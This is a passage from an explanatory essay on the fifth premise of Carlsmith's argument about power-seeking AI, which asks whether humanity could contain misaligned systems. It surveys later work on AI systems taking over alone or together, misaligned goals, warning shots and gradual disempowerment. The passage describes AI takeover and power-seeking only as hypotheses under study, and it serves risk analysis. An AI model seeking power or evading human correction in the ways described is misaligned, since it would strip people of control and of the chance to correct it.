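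Carlsmith replied that Lifland's approach was too broad, because reaching a very good future also means avoiding misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that people need to reach a state where no one deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that he could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to avoid them. That seems right for premise 5, because if a country shuts down a rogue system but leaves every developer free to build another, the premise could still turn out to be true by 2070.

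### What later work does with the step

The shorter version of Carlsmith's report keeps the step. He took a different approach to the same question in a 2024 essay on "first critical tries". People sometimes say that alignment is frightening because nobody can learn from failure on the first try that matters. Carlsmith takes this to mean the first time AI systems could take over if they tried. He distinguishes cases where one system could take over, where several could by coordinating, and where many could without coordinating, because they seek power at around the same time.

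This divides the problem by whether AI systems could take over, rather than by whether they do a trillion dollars of damage. People can learn from a failure if the systems involved could not have taken over, however much damage they did. Once some systems could, people survive only if those systems don't try. Carlsmith thought it plausible, and worth working towards, that no single system would ever have that ability, but he thought it would be harder to prevent many widely used systems from having it together. For someone judging premise 5, the essay replaces a vague question about containing damage with a more precise one about what the systems could do.

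Others have removed the step. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, uses four premises to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The first is that people could by then build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity. The others are that people would build them, that the systems would be misaligned and that they would try to take power. Most of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's fifth premise is now in Dung's first, in the word "capable". A system that people could reliably contain would not be capable in this sense, so a reader who trusts human defences should object to the first premise.

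*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) focuses on evidence about whether AI systems will develop the wrong goals and seek power to reach them. This evidence bears mainly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Even if it were conclusive, it would not show whether people could stop such systems.

*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of its case, describes extinction as the default outcome unless governments intervene to halt development. Correction then has to come much earlier, by stopping the research before a dangerous system exists, and the institute has little hope of containing one afterwards. By contrast, *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* analyzes the chance of a successful warning shot separately, much as Nanda had recommended. The post supports an immediate halt, but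 it also examines whether some less-than-existential harm could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence.

Other researchers have since argued that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. Governments and economies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines outcompeted people at nearly everything, including decision-making, art and companionship, institutions might gradually stop responding to what people want. This is close to the piecemeal loss that Garfinkel asked about, but there would be no misaligned system to find and shut down. Premises 4 and 5 don't cover this kind of disempowerment, so a low probability for premise 5 is no reason to think it unlikely.
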